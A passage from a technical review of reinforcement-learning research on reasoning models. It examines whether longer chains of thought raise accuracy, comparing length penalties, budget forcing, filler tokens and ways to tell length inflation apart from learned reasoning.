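The most controlled comparison is in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained three models many times each, varying how strongly the training discouraged long responses. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. All three trained on the DAPO-Math-17K problems with 16 responses per question, no KL penalty and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Every run of a given model had the same number of steps. The researchers also trained the distilled model on programming problems in a separate set of runs.

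On all three models they used a penalty called ALP, with the reward

$$r = c - \beta L\,\max\!\left(p,\ \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the response's length, $p$ is the model's current accuracy on the question and $G$ is the group size. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a response of 5,000 tokens loses 0.5 points on a question the model always solves, but only 0.03 on one it never solves. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives an ordinary DAPO run. On the distilled model they also tried two other methods, one that lowers the reward of correct responses that are long compared with other correct ones, and one that gives short correct responses more weight in the loss.

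For the distilled model, the most accurate policy on each of four mathematics benchmarks gave responses of intermediate length, and accuracy dropped among the policies with the longest responses. The two programming benchmarks showed the same pattern. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best run with a penalty scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens per response, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The gap is about one and a half of the benchmark's 30 problems. The team sampled each problem 64 times, so the scores are fairly precise for these two policies, but another training seed could have produced different scores.

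The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty did as well as its best penalized run or slightly better. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The Qwen3-4B-Base policy with the longest outputs therefore wrote too much for AIME 2024 but apparently not for AIME 2025.

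The ALP runs of any one model differed only in the penalty, so the penalty caused the differences in accuracy, apart from chance variation between runs. It may not have acted through length alone, because ALP penalizes length most on questions that the model already solves, which changes how much the model learns from easy and hard questions. But all three ways of discouraging length gave similar curves on the distilled model, so a peculiarity of ALP is unlikely to explain the differences.

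Nohara and colleagues also tested two other explanations on the distilled model. The first was that policies that write little do worse because they have fewer tokens to learn from. But strongly penalized runs still did worse when every run got the same computing time, which gave the penalized runs extra steps. The second was that accuracy fell at the long end because responses ran out of room. It still fell when the team raised the limit for test responses from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, but most responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one. Some of these may never have ended, for instance because the model was repeating itself, and such responses could still account for part of the decline.

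### Why the most common answer keeps improving

Nohara and colleagues measured mode accuracy, the share of problems for which the most common answer among the samples is correct. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with response length, even where the accuracy of single responses levelled off or fell, as it did among the policies with the longest responses.

A policy's most common answer can be right on more problems while its accuracy falls, if its answers also become more scattered. Suppose one policy's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer in 90% of its responses to each problem. If all its other responses are wrong, its accuracy is 54%. A policy that writes longer responses might have the right answer as its most common one on 70 problems, but give its most common answer only 75% of the time. If its other responses are also all wrong, its accuracy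 is 52.5%.

Mode leakage, the share of responses that give some other answer, is 10% for the first of these policies and 25% for the second. In the Qwen3-4B-Base runs on MATH-500, it rose steadily with length. For the other two models, it was high for both the shortest and the longest policies. The shortest did not yet give any one answer consistently, while the longest had a good most common answer but gave other answers more often. A longer policy would therefore suit someone who samples many responses and takes a vote better than someone who samples only one.

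It is less clear why long responses scatter. Each sampled token is a random choice, so a longer response has more chances to go wrong. Responses that never finish would probably also count as leakage. Repeating the test at a lower sampling temperature, which makes each choice less random, would show how much of the scatter comes from sampling.

This account extends an earlier one by Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who studied what happens when a fixed model has to think for longer. As Nohara and colleagues describe it, their simplified theory treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, and the reward falls off around the correct answer with width $s$. If the centre of the model's answers is a distance $d$ from the correct answer, the expected reward is proportional to

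$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2+s^2)}\right)$$

which is highest when $\sigma^2+s^2=d^2$. If the model's typical answer is well off the mark, a little more spread makes it likelier that some responses land near the correct answer, and too much spread wastes them. Extra thinking could therefore raise accuracy at first just by making the guesses more varied.

The theory fits real mathematics problems only loosely, since an answer of 202 earns no reward when the correct one is 203. It also assumes that the typical answer stays the same. In the trained policies, however, the typical answer became correct on more problems as length grew, which more varied guessing would not explain. This is some of the best evidence that longer reasoning has a real benefit, although the same runs show that it also has a drawback.

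### Shorter responses at the same accuracy

Training can also shorten responses without a length penalty. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of just four AIME problems each. The models' average success rates on these sets were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. On all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. A model might partly learn the answers to so few problems, so the results on other problems matter more.

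For those, the team trained on eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set, using PPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and engineering, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AMC 2023. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Responses without a boxed answer lost a point of reward, so some of the MMLU-STEM gain may have come from the model boxing its answers more often.

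The decoding method also affected the result. Under greedy decoding, the shortened 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 81% on MATH-500, compared with 70% for the original. With random sampling, the original scored higher, at 84.3%. It is fair to conclude that halving the length lowered this model's mathematics accuracy by a few points under normal sampling, not that it improved its reasoning.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) provide a cleaner case in *HAPO*. Their method rewards correct responses that are shorter than the shortest correct response so far to the same training question. To measure the effect of this reward, they also trained with the length term set to zero, which left GRPO with an ordinary correctness reward. They used 2,000 training questions and averaged the results over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

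| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.1% | 66.0% | 7,710 | 5,674 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 70.8% | 71.6% | 4,764 | 4,355 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 42.5% | 43.5% | 1,681 | 844 |

The distilled model improved on all three benchmarks and wrote less on each. The reward did not favour short responses, much as in the correctness-only run by Xin and colleagues. Huang and colleagues suspect their training questions were fairly easy, but leave the cause open. Most of the reduction in length for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came from AIME, where it solved only about 3% of problems, so it may mainly have stopped rambling on problems it could not solve.

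In these runs, training on correct answers both shortened responses and raised accuracy, so the runs do not show that shortening raised accuracy. Deliberate shortening made responses shorter still but lowered accuracy. With the length term at full weight, the distilled model averaged 3,937 tokens and 62.2% accuracy.

Lowering the weight of the length term to a tenth gave almost the same average length, 3,934 tokens, but only 59.0% accuracy. This 3.2-point difference between the two policies shows that average length alone does not determine accuracy. Oddly, the weaker length term reduced accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization may be responsible. Dividing by the standard deviation does cancel most of the weight's effect in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

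### Shortening and still gaining

The way a penalty enters the reward may explain why some methods lose accuracy. In Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the proposed method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$r = \frac{R}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

$R$ is the task reward, $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ was 0.33 in the main runs. A correct response earns 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length and 0.60 at twice that length. A wrong response earns 0 at any length, so shortening it does not increase its reward. When the team instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, length fell quickly and performance collapsed, regardless of the penalty's strength.

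They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B with ordinary GRPO and with GR³.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8%, 6,385 tokens | 90.3%, 7,256 tokens | 93.0%, 3,090 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

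GR³ scored higher than GRPO on all four benchmarks with far fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 41.6% compared with GRPO's 42.4%, again with about a third fewer tokens. So most of the content of GRPO's longer responses was unnecessary for this model. Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ does better because shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, but their comparison does not separate this effect from the new reward's other effects.

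Shortening responses with a hard limit worked less well. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a method that cut training responses off at 8,000 tokens reached 34.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 6,684 tokens. GRPO reached 41.0% with 12,885 tokens, and GR³ reached 44.0% with 8,760. A fixed limit shortens the responses to hard problems, which may need more tokens, while GR³ compares each response with others to the same question. Even GR³ gained little over the starting model when its penalty was strong ($\alpha = 1$).

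*To Think or Not to Think* gives a reason why an average can hide both useful and useless length. On GSM8K and MATH-500, length mattered mainly for questions that the Qwen3 models solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower well above or below it. The weaker effect on other questions is partly arithmetic, because accuracy has little room to vary with length when the model almost always or almost never solves a question. But a short-answer reward also raised accuracy on some of the questions in the 25% to 75% range, which suggests that the model was abandoning correct answers it had already found in longer attempts.

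Training that favours short responses can make them longer. When Qwen3-4B trained with $L/L_{\max}$ subtracted from its correctness reward, responses first shortened, then grew again, mainly because wrong responses got longer. Nohara and colleagues found that GFPO, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the eight shortest, led to longer responses than the ordinary run. They suspect that discarding the longest responses also removed the penalty on long wrong ones. An experimenter who assumed that these interventions had shortened responses would misread the results.

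### A base model that gained by writing more

Most of these shortening experiments began with models that had copied long reasoning, so there was plenty to cut. *FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, started instead from a base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. With DAPO, the model's responses levelled off at about 4,000 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 50%. With FIPO, responses grew past 10,000 tokens and accuracy reached about 56%, with a peak of 58%. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 38% with DAPO and 43% with FIPO.

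The reward did not encourage length, and it penalized responses longer than 16,384 tokens. Whereas DAPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, FIPO adjusts each token's advantage according to how the updates so far have changed the probability of that token and the ones after it. The weight given to a change halves with every 32 tokens of distance. If the policy has become more likely to write that stretch of text, the token's advantage grows in magnitude by up to 20%, so the token is reinforced more in correct responses and penalized more in wrong ones.

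Length and accuracy rose together throughout the run, and the Qwen Pilot team concludes that FIPO turns longer responses into deeper reasoning. But the experiment can't establish whether the added length caused the accuracy gain. Better credit assignment could have improved the model directly, with longer responses as a by-product, or it could have raised accuracy by making the model write more.

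FIPO also made eight updates on each batch of sampled responses, while the DAPO baseline made sixteen, and this difference could affect length by itself. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that responses got shorter and scores fell under DAPO's default of sixteen updates per batch. With a smaller batch and one update, length rose steadily and scores stayed stable. A DAPO run with eight updates would show how much of FIPO's lead comes from this setting.

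The team's smaller runs suggest the method can improve accuracy without lengthening responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, FIPO scored 40% on AIME 2024 and DAPO 36%, while responses stayed at around 1,200 tokens under both. The lead on AIME 2025 was only one point, and FIPO also used groups of 32 responses instead of 16, so this comparison is also confounded.

Two variations on the 32-billion-parameter run made responses even longer, one by loosening the clipping limit on upward updates and the other by raising the response limit from about 20,000 to 25,000 tokens. In both, responses grew rapidly early in training, but accuracy improved less than in the standard FIPO run. The extra text included repetition, irrelevant formatting and attempts at self-correction before the model could reliably carry out a single step. Both changes also affected training in other ways, but they show that not every kind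 of added length helped this model.

The team also plotted the average advantage over all tokens, which may help explain why responses kept growing. This average is the net pressure $\Phi$ from Han and colleagues' analysis divided by the number of tokens. It fell during the DAPO run and rose during the FIPO run. By that analysis, the long responses in FIPO were increasingly the successful ones, so training reinforced them. This does not show whether they succeeded because of their length.

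On AIME 2024, the most common answer among 32 responses was correct for 60% of problems with DAPO and 73% with FIPO, more than twice the gain for single responses. This fits the finding that longer policies improve the typical answer most. But on AIME 2025, the same measure rose only from 47% to 50%, a difference of one problem. The number of problems with at least one correct response among 32 rose by one on each test, so FIPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

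A more direct test would be to train FIPO with a length penalty that starts at 4,000 tokens. If FIPO still beat DAPO by six points, the longer responses would not be the cause of its lead.

### Stopping a model early

Training always changes more than length. Researchers can avoid this by controlling how long a model reasons without training it further. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this in 2025, called budget forcing, with the model s1-32B. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the experimenter ends the reasoning at a chosen limit by inserting the marker that triggers the answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the experimenter suppresses that marker when the model would otherwise stop and adds the word "Wait". Under budget forcing, s1-32B became more accurate as it used more computation.

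Stopping a chain of thought early usually lowers accuracy. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reports Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 when the model had to answer after a fixed number of thinking tokens.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Original model | Compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 33.6% |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 34.6% |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 36.6% |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 31.0% |
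| 16,000 | 90.0% | 28.8% |

The original model gained almost 16 points. It had to give an answer at every limit, so missing answers cannot explain the gain, as they can in ordinary truncation. Some of the later tokens clearly helped the model answer correctly.

The compressed version became less accurate after 4,000 tokens, though not all the compressed versions in the paper did. Like the original, it had to answer every time, so the extra thinking replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The same number of tokens on the same problems helped the original but harmed a copy damaged by compression, so the value of the tokens depended on how the model used them.

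Early stopping also exaggerates how much length a problem needs. A model that would normally write 6,000 tokens may have only a promising set-up by 1,000, while one trained to be brief might already have finished. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version of it that reasons more concisely. The concise version solved 27 more of a set of hard problems within 8,000 tokens, with a confidence interval from 1 to 53. The two were level by 32,000 tokens, and the original was ahead when there was no limit. The paper concludes that a larger budget helps because it lets a long chain of thought finish, and that much of such a chain contributes nothing to the answer. But the original's lead without a limit suggests that the concise version also leaves out something that hard problems need.

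### Making a model continue

Making a model reason past the point where it would have stopped gives less consistent results. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared long responses that R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, produced without intervention with responses that had been lengthened by budget forcing.

| Tokens | Naturally long | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
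| 8,000 to 10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000 to 12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The paper takes the close match as proof that overthinking happens naturally and is not an artefact of the forcing. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because responses that run long naturally tend to belong to harder problems, which would lower their accuracy even if every extra token helped. Also, only 312 natural responses exceeded 8,000 tokens, or about 100 in each range, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points. A separate analysis of MATH-500 by difficulty is more informative. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest, so forcing one length on every problem would make some responses too long and others too short.

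Forcing a model to keep reasoning does help when something has made it stop too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason more briefly when their prompt contains a long additional input. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to finished reasoning on olympiad problems, written under that condition, made both models tested more accurate. The sentence worked better when the long input was removed and the reasoning was kept the same, and the models also spent longer reviewing their solutions.

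The effect of forcing longer reasoning also depends on how a model was trained. *SkillFactory* (2025) let three models think for 4,096 tokens, then prompted them for another attempt, with a limit of 8,192 tokens in total. One model had been trained only with reinforcement learning, another had imitated DeepSeek-R1, and the third had learned from its own outputs, rearranged to include retries and reflection.

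| Model | Countdown | Acronym task |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.8% to 15.0% | 10.2% to 8.0% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 7.1% to 11.8% | 9.1% to 11.0% |
| SkillFactory | 17.5% to 22.8% | 10.8% to 10.5% |

On Countdown, the two models that had learned from examples of long reasoning gained about five points, and the other gained about one. Practice at starting again may have let those two models use the extra attempt. Part of the gain came simply from the prompt sometimes breaking a model out of a loop of repeated text. On the acronym task, only the model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 improved.

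A newer test supports the same conclusion. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RLVR with a 4,000-token budget, which improved the model's accuracy within that budget but reduced its gains from a larger one. The researchers then took the model's finished reasoning, removed the final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens but did not recover the gains that a larger budget usually brings. Evidently, a model can learn to finish its useful reasoning by a certain point, after which more length helps little.

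If forcing a model to write longer fails to raise its accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the length it learns in training doesn't help. RLVR can teach a model when to continue, for example when an answer looks doubtful, and how to use the extra tokens. Appending "Wait" makes the model continue whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of problems, and a forced check corrects a fifth of its wrong answers but spoils 6% of its right ones. It gains 4 points and loses 4.8, so its accuracy falls by 0.8 points. A model that ran the same check only on its doubtful answers could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss.

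### Tokens with nothing in them

Longer responses also give a model more computation, whatever the words mean. To test whether that alone helps, researchers replace the chain of thought with filler tokens, such as dots. In an early version of this test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the reasoning with repeated dots, from none up to the length of the longest chain of thought the model had written for that question. If reasoning helped because of the extra computation, the dots should help too.

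According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, models released before 2024 did not benefit from meaningless extra tokens before the answer, but newer models do in some tests. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems without reasoning first, it got 45% right, and 51% when a meaningless sequence of numbers came before the answer. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

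*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler tokens made open-weight models more accurate on questions that require adding two facts the model has to recall. Adding 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, as expected, since a model reads from left to right and can't work on a question it has not yet seen. Neither model had been trained by reinforcement learning to write chains of thought, so the ability to use filler tokens does not depend on RLVR.

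The benefit does not extend to every kind of task. *Think Fast* (2026) gave frontier models up to 1,000 counting tokens and found practically no effect on accuracy when results were pooled across its benchmarks. One extra copy of the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models a little, but further copies added nothing. The two positive studies used narrower sets of problems, mainly arithmetic and short chains of facts, so averaging over a broader set of tasks could hide a small benefit on those problems.

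*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) offers a reason why the type of task matters. It found that filler tokens such as dots can replace a chain of thought on certain problems whose parts can be computed in parallel, if the model has learned to use them. Each filler token gives the network room for more computation but doesn't record an intermediate result for the next step to use. Competition problems usually need such results. In the coin problem from Xin and colleagues' runs, the model had to work out that 21 coins per bag gave a total of exactly 200 before it had a reason to try 29.

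## How can length inflation be told from learned reasoning?

When accuracy and response length rise together, the model has not necessarily learned to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues show this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model that is weak at mathematics. They took an existing version that had been trained further on FineMath, a collection of mathematical text, and trained a copy of that version on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems joined to their solutions. They ran Dr. GRPO on all three models and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks.

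| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With FineMath | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With FineMath and NuminaMath | 0.14% | 20.7% |

When a Llama model was trained with GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, as R1-Zero's had. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy without the same growth in length, so the model did not need most of the extra text to solve more problems. Someone who saw only the GRPO run would probably conclude instead that a small Llama model can learn long reasoning once it has been trained on enough mathematics.

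The accuracy curve can also overstate what a model learned. The model with the most mathematical training started at 0.14% accuracy, below the original Llama, perhaps because the prompt template did not suit a model trained on plain questions and solutions. Some of its 20-point gain may reflect ability it already had but the template had hidden.

### Right and wrong answers

Reporting length separately for right and wrong answers can reveal one kind of inflation, in which only the wrong answers grow. GRPO could cause this because it penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong answers to grade-school problems grew by 14 tokens while right ones did not. But their model probably got only about 20 of the 100 test questions wrong, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

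Liu and colleagues made the same split for R1-Zero and its base model on 500 questions from the MATH dataset. They measured length in characters and left out truncated responses.

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 |

Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long during training. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training, so this comparison gives no evidence that training lengthened wrong answers disproportionately.

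It could still have missed such an effect. R1-Zero solved most of the questions the base model got wrong, so its remaining wrong answers are mostly to harder questions. Leaving out truncated responses removes the longest ones. The split also cannot show whether the right answers needed eight times as much text.

### Hard questions take longer and go wrong more often

A difference in length between right and wrong answers is also poor evidence that length causes errors. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which solved 52% of AIME 2024, averaged 7,634 tokens for right answers and 19,420 for wrong ones. Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce that gap.

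Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The model writes 6,000 tokens on each easy problem and is right 90% of the time, and it writes 21,000 tokens on each hard problem and is right 10% of the time. Right answers then average 7,500 tokens and wrong ones 19,500, with an overall accuracy of 50%. These figures are close to the real ones, but length cannot have caused any of the errors in this example because every response to a given problem has the same length.

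Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. Yi and colleagues took 150 problems from five benchmarks, sampled ten responses to each and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and 5,910 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Differences in difficulty between problems therefore cannot fully explain why wrong responses are longer.

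In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared the length and accuracy of responses to the same question, using ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They sampled 16 responses per question and subtracted the question's average from each response's length and score. For most models, shorter responses were more often right, and in mathematics the relationship was stronger on harder questions. On easier questions, some DeepSeek models did better when they wrote more.

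The relationship between length and accuracy need not be linear. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares each model's responses to the same AIME problem and finds that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls for both Qwen3 and gpt-oss, so a single correlation could hide the initial rise.

Even among responses to the same question, the direction of causation between length and accuracy is unclear. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) notes that a longer response may reflect a model's recognition that a question is hard, or may itself introduce errors. An early mistake could also cause both a long response and a wrong answer.

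To test whether failed attempts in the reasoning do harm themselves, Feng and colleagues took wrong responses to competition problems and deleted an approach that the model had tried and abandoned. The model then continued from the shortened text eight times. For comparison, it also continued from the text with the failed attempt still in place. Deleting the last failed attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% and that of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 16.5% to 27.3%.

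A failed attempt can make later reasoning worse even after the model has abandoned it. The effect probably isn't the same size for all failed attempts, because the researchers edited only responses that had ended in a wrong answer. The experiment also used models that had already been trained, so it cannot show why responses grew during training.

### Questions the model always gets right

If responses grow on questions that a model already solves every time, the added text can't be raising accuracy there. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions where every response in the group was correct at the start of GRPO training. Such groups produce no update, but responses to these questions still got longer, on both training and test questions.

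The growth in response length on easy questions must have come from updates on other questions, since the same parameters produce all the responses. Training the same base model to imitate worked reasoning, without reinforcement learning, also produced this growth. GRPO's division by length therefore cannot be its only cause.

Wu and colleagues also counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. During training, these words became more common both on questions the model always solved and on questions it solved less than 60% of the time, and the increase was larger on the hard questions. They conclude that the model learns habits on hard questions, where the habits help, and then applies them to easy ones. That would explain the pattern, but the counts do not measure whether the habits helped on the hard questions.

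This diagnostic therefore detects waste well but gives little information about the rest of the growth. A model could write useless checks on easy questions and useful ones on hard questions. The set of easy questions also depends on how many responses the experimenter samples. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, it will get 16 out of 16 right in 44% of cases, even though an extra check might still prevent an occasional error.

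### Truncation and repetition

Truncation can lower accuracy without any change in reasoning, so length curves should be read alongside completion rates. Chen and colleagues treat the share of responses that finish as a warning sign during training. If this share falls while responses grow, more responses are reaching the length limit before they finish. If it rises, some of the gain in accuracy may come only from responses that now reach an answer.

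Truncation does not fully explain why longer responses are more often wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined responses to six mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Responses near the limit were almost always wrong, but even among those that finished well short of it, longer responses were more often wrong. This pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation. The comparison combined easy and hard questions, so difficulty may account for part of the pattern.

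A high completion rate does not show that the text is useful, since a model can pad a response and still finish it. A program can detect repetition, one form of padding, for example with Yeo and colleagues' check for repeated runs of 40 tokens. This would catch a response that repeatedly copies the same algebra, as models trained with length rewards sometimes did, but not one that repeats a failed argument in new words. It could also flag useful work, because a model that tests several candidate answers in turn may write nearly the same lines for each.

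### Accuracy at matched length

A more direct test is to remove some of the length and see whether accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues did this with Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), which acts only on groups where every response is correct. It cuts off any response that exceeds the group's average length by more than three standard deviations, then checks the answer again. If the answer was lost in the cut, the response loses its reward, so the policy learns to avoid such lengths on questions it already solves. DOT cut fewer than 0.5% of responses.

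They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the full method and with several variations.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| DOT | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens | 80.6%, 3,140 tokens |
| No outlier truncation | 51.5%, 6,879 tokens | 81.3%, 4,851 tokens |
| Outlier truncation in all groups | 47.8%, 5,071 tokens | 79.7%, 3,014 tokens |
| DOT with the loss averaged over all tokens | 49.5%, 6,334 tokens | 79.4%, 3,964 tokens |

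Without outlier truncation, the model wrote about 1,700 more tokens per response on each benchmark, but its accuracy was within a point of the DOT model's, so the extra tokens apparently had almost no effect on accuracy.

When the team applied truncation to all groups, average length was almost the same as with DOT, but AIME accuracy was 4.4 points lower. Matching two models on average length can therefore hide an important difference, because one may use fewer tokens on easy questions while the other cuts hard solutions short. On AIME, 4.4 points is little more than one problem, and another training seed might give a smaller gap.

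Results from the 32-billion-parameter model show more clearly that the value of length depends on the question. After DOT training with a 4,000-token limit, the model wrote about a quarter as much as before on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Its accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500, at 94.5% compared with 94.3%, but fell from 72.4% to 65.3% on AIME. With an 8,000-token limit, it scored 73.2% on AIME using 4,151 tokens, compared with 10,299 before training. Most of the original text was therefore unnecessary even on AIME, but the 2,622 tokens it wrote after training with the lower limit were too few to maintain its accuracy.

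These comparisons test models after they have been trained to be brief. The comparisons therefore avoid the main weakness of early stopping, which cuts off solutions that a briefer model would already have finished.

### A rerun with a different loss

The Llama experiment suggests another check, which is to repeat the training with a different way of averaging the loss. If length changes a lot and accuracy doesn't, the longer run contains inflation. The code change is small, but repeating the training doubles the compute.

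Giving tokens equal weight can make responses shorter or longer. Dr. GRPO weights every token equally, and responses grew less with it than with GRPO. Averaging over all tokens also gives equal weight to every token in a group, but in the DOT experiment it lengthened AIME responses from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the growth to this average giving long responses more influence. Experimenters should therefore check for large increases in length as well as decreases.

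If accuracy also changes, the rerun is harder to interpret, because the more accurate run may have improved through better updates rather than its length, as LUSPO may have. Repeating each run with several seeds would at least show whether the differences are larger than the ordinary variation between seeds.

Changing the prompt can also reveal unnecessary length. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a short prompt or a detailed one that described useful reasoning steps and suggested words such as "wait". The model reached similar accuracy with both but wrote shorter responses with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which may have been too small to follow the longer instructions.

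### What does the word "wait" show?

Base models already write words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", though researchers often cite more frequent use of them as evidence that a model has learned to check its work. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, was given a question about an element chosen at random from the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle. It wrote that it was overthinking, started again and gave a correct formula for the number of elements in the first rows. On a problem about two dog walkers, it found that its equation had no valid solution and proposed to verify the conditions.

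Counting words that suggest reflection is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their list because they often appeared without real reflection. Even the stricter list wrongly flagged a response that planned to try successive values of a number and "check again" after each, which is ordinary search rather than a review of earlier work. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to identify reflection, but it wrongly flagged a response that only tried 496 and then 492 as the answer to a question about multiples. They reduced both kinds of error by counting only the cases where the two methods agreed.

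They then tested whether R1-Zero was more accurate when it reflected. They chose questions on which it reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. Those with reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions and no more accurate on the rest. This is weak evidence against reflection, but a rise in reflection does not by itself show that reasoning has improved.

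Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 5,000 synthetic solutions written to include reflection and verification. Its responses to MATH problems grew from 630 to 1,151 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 19.7%. Another copy, trained on 50,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, reached 82.9%. The two datasets differed in size as well as quality, but the first result shows that a model can learn to write responses that look carefully reasoned while solving far fewer problems than before.

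d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes of strategy. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and also trained the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o then labelled over a million responses according to whether the model changed its approach partway through. Only 6.3% contained such a change, and the share did not grow with training.

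Their most striking comparison also illustrates the difficulty confound. Across all three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of responses with a change of strategy and 16.4% of those without one. But about 83% of the responses with a change came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, at the highest sampling temperature, responses with a change were 11.8 points less accurate, and the gap shrank to 6.2 points when they compared responses to the same problem. Differences between problems therefore accounted for about half of the gap in mathematics.

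### Does checking help on hard questions?

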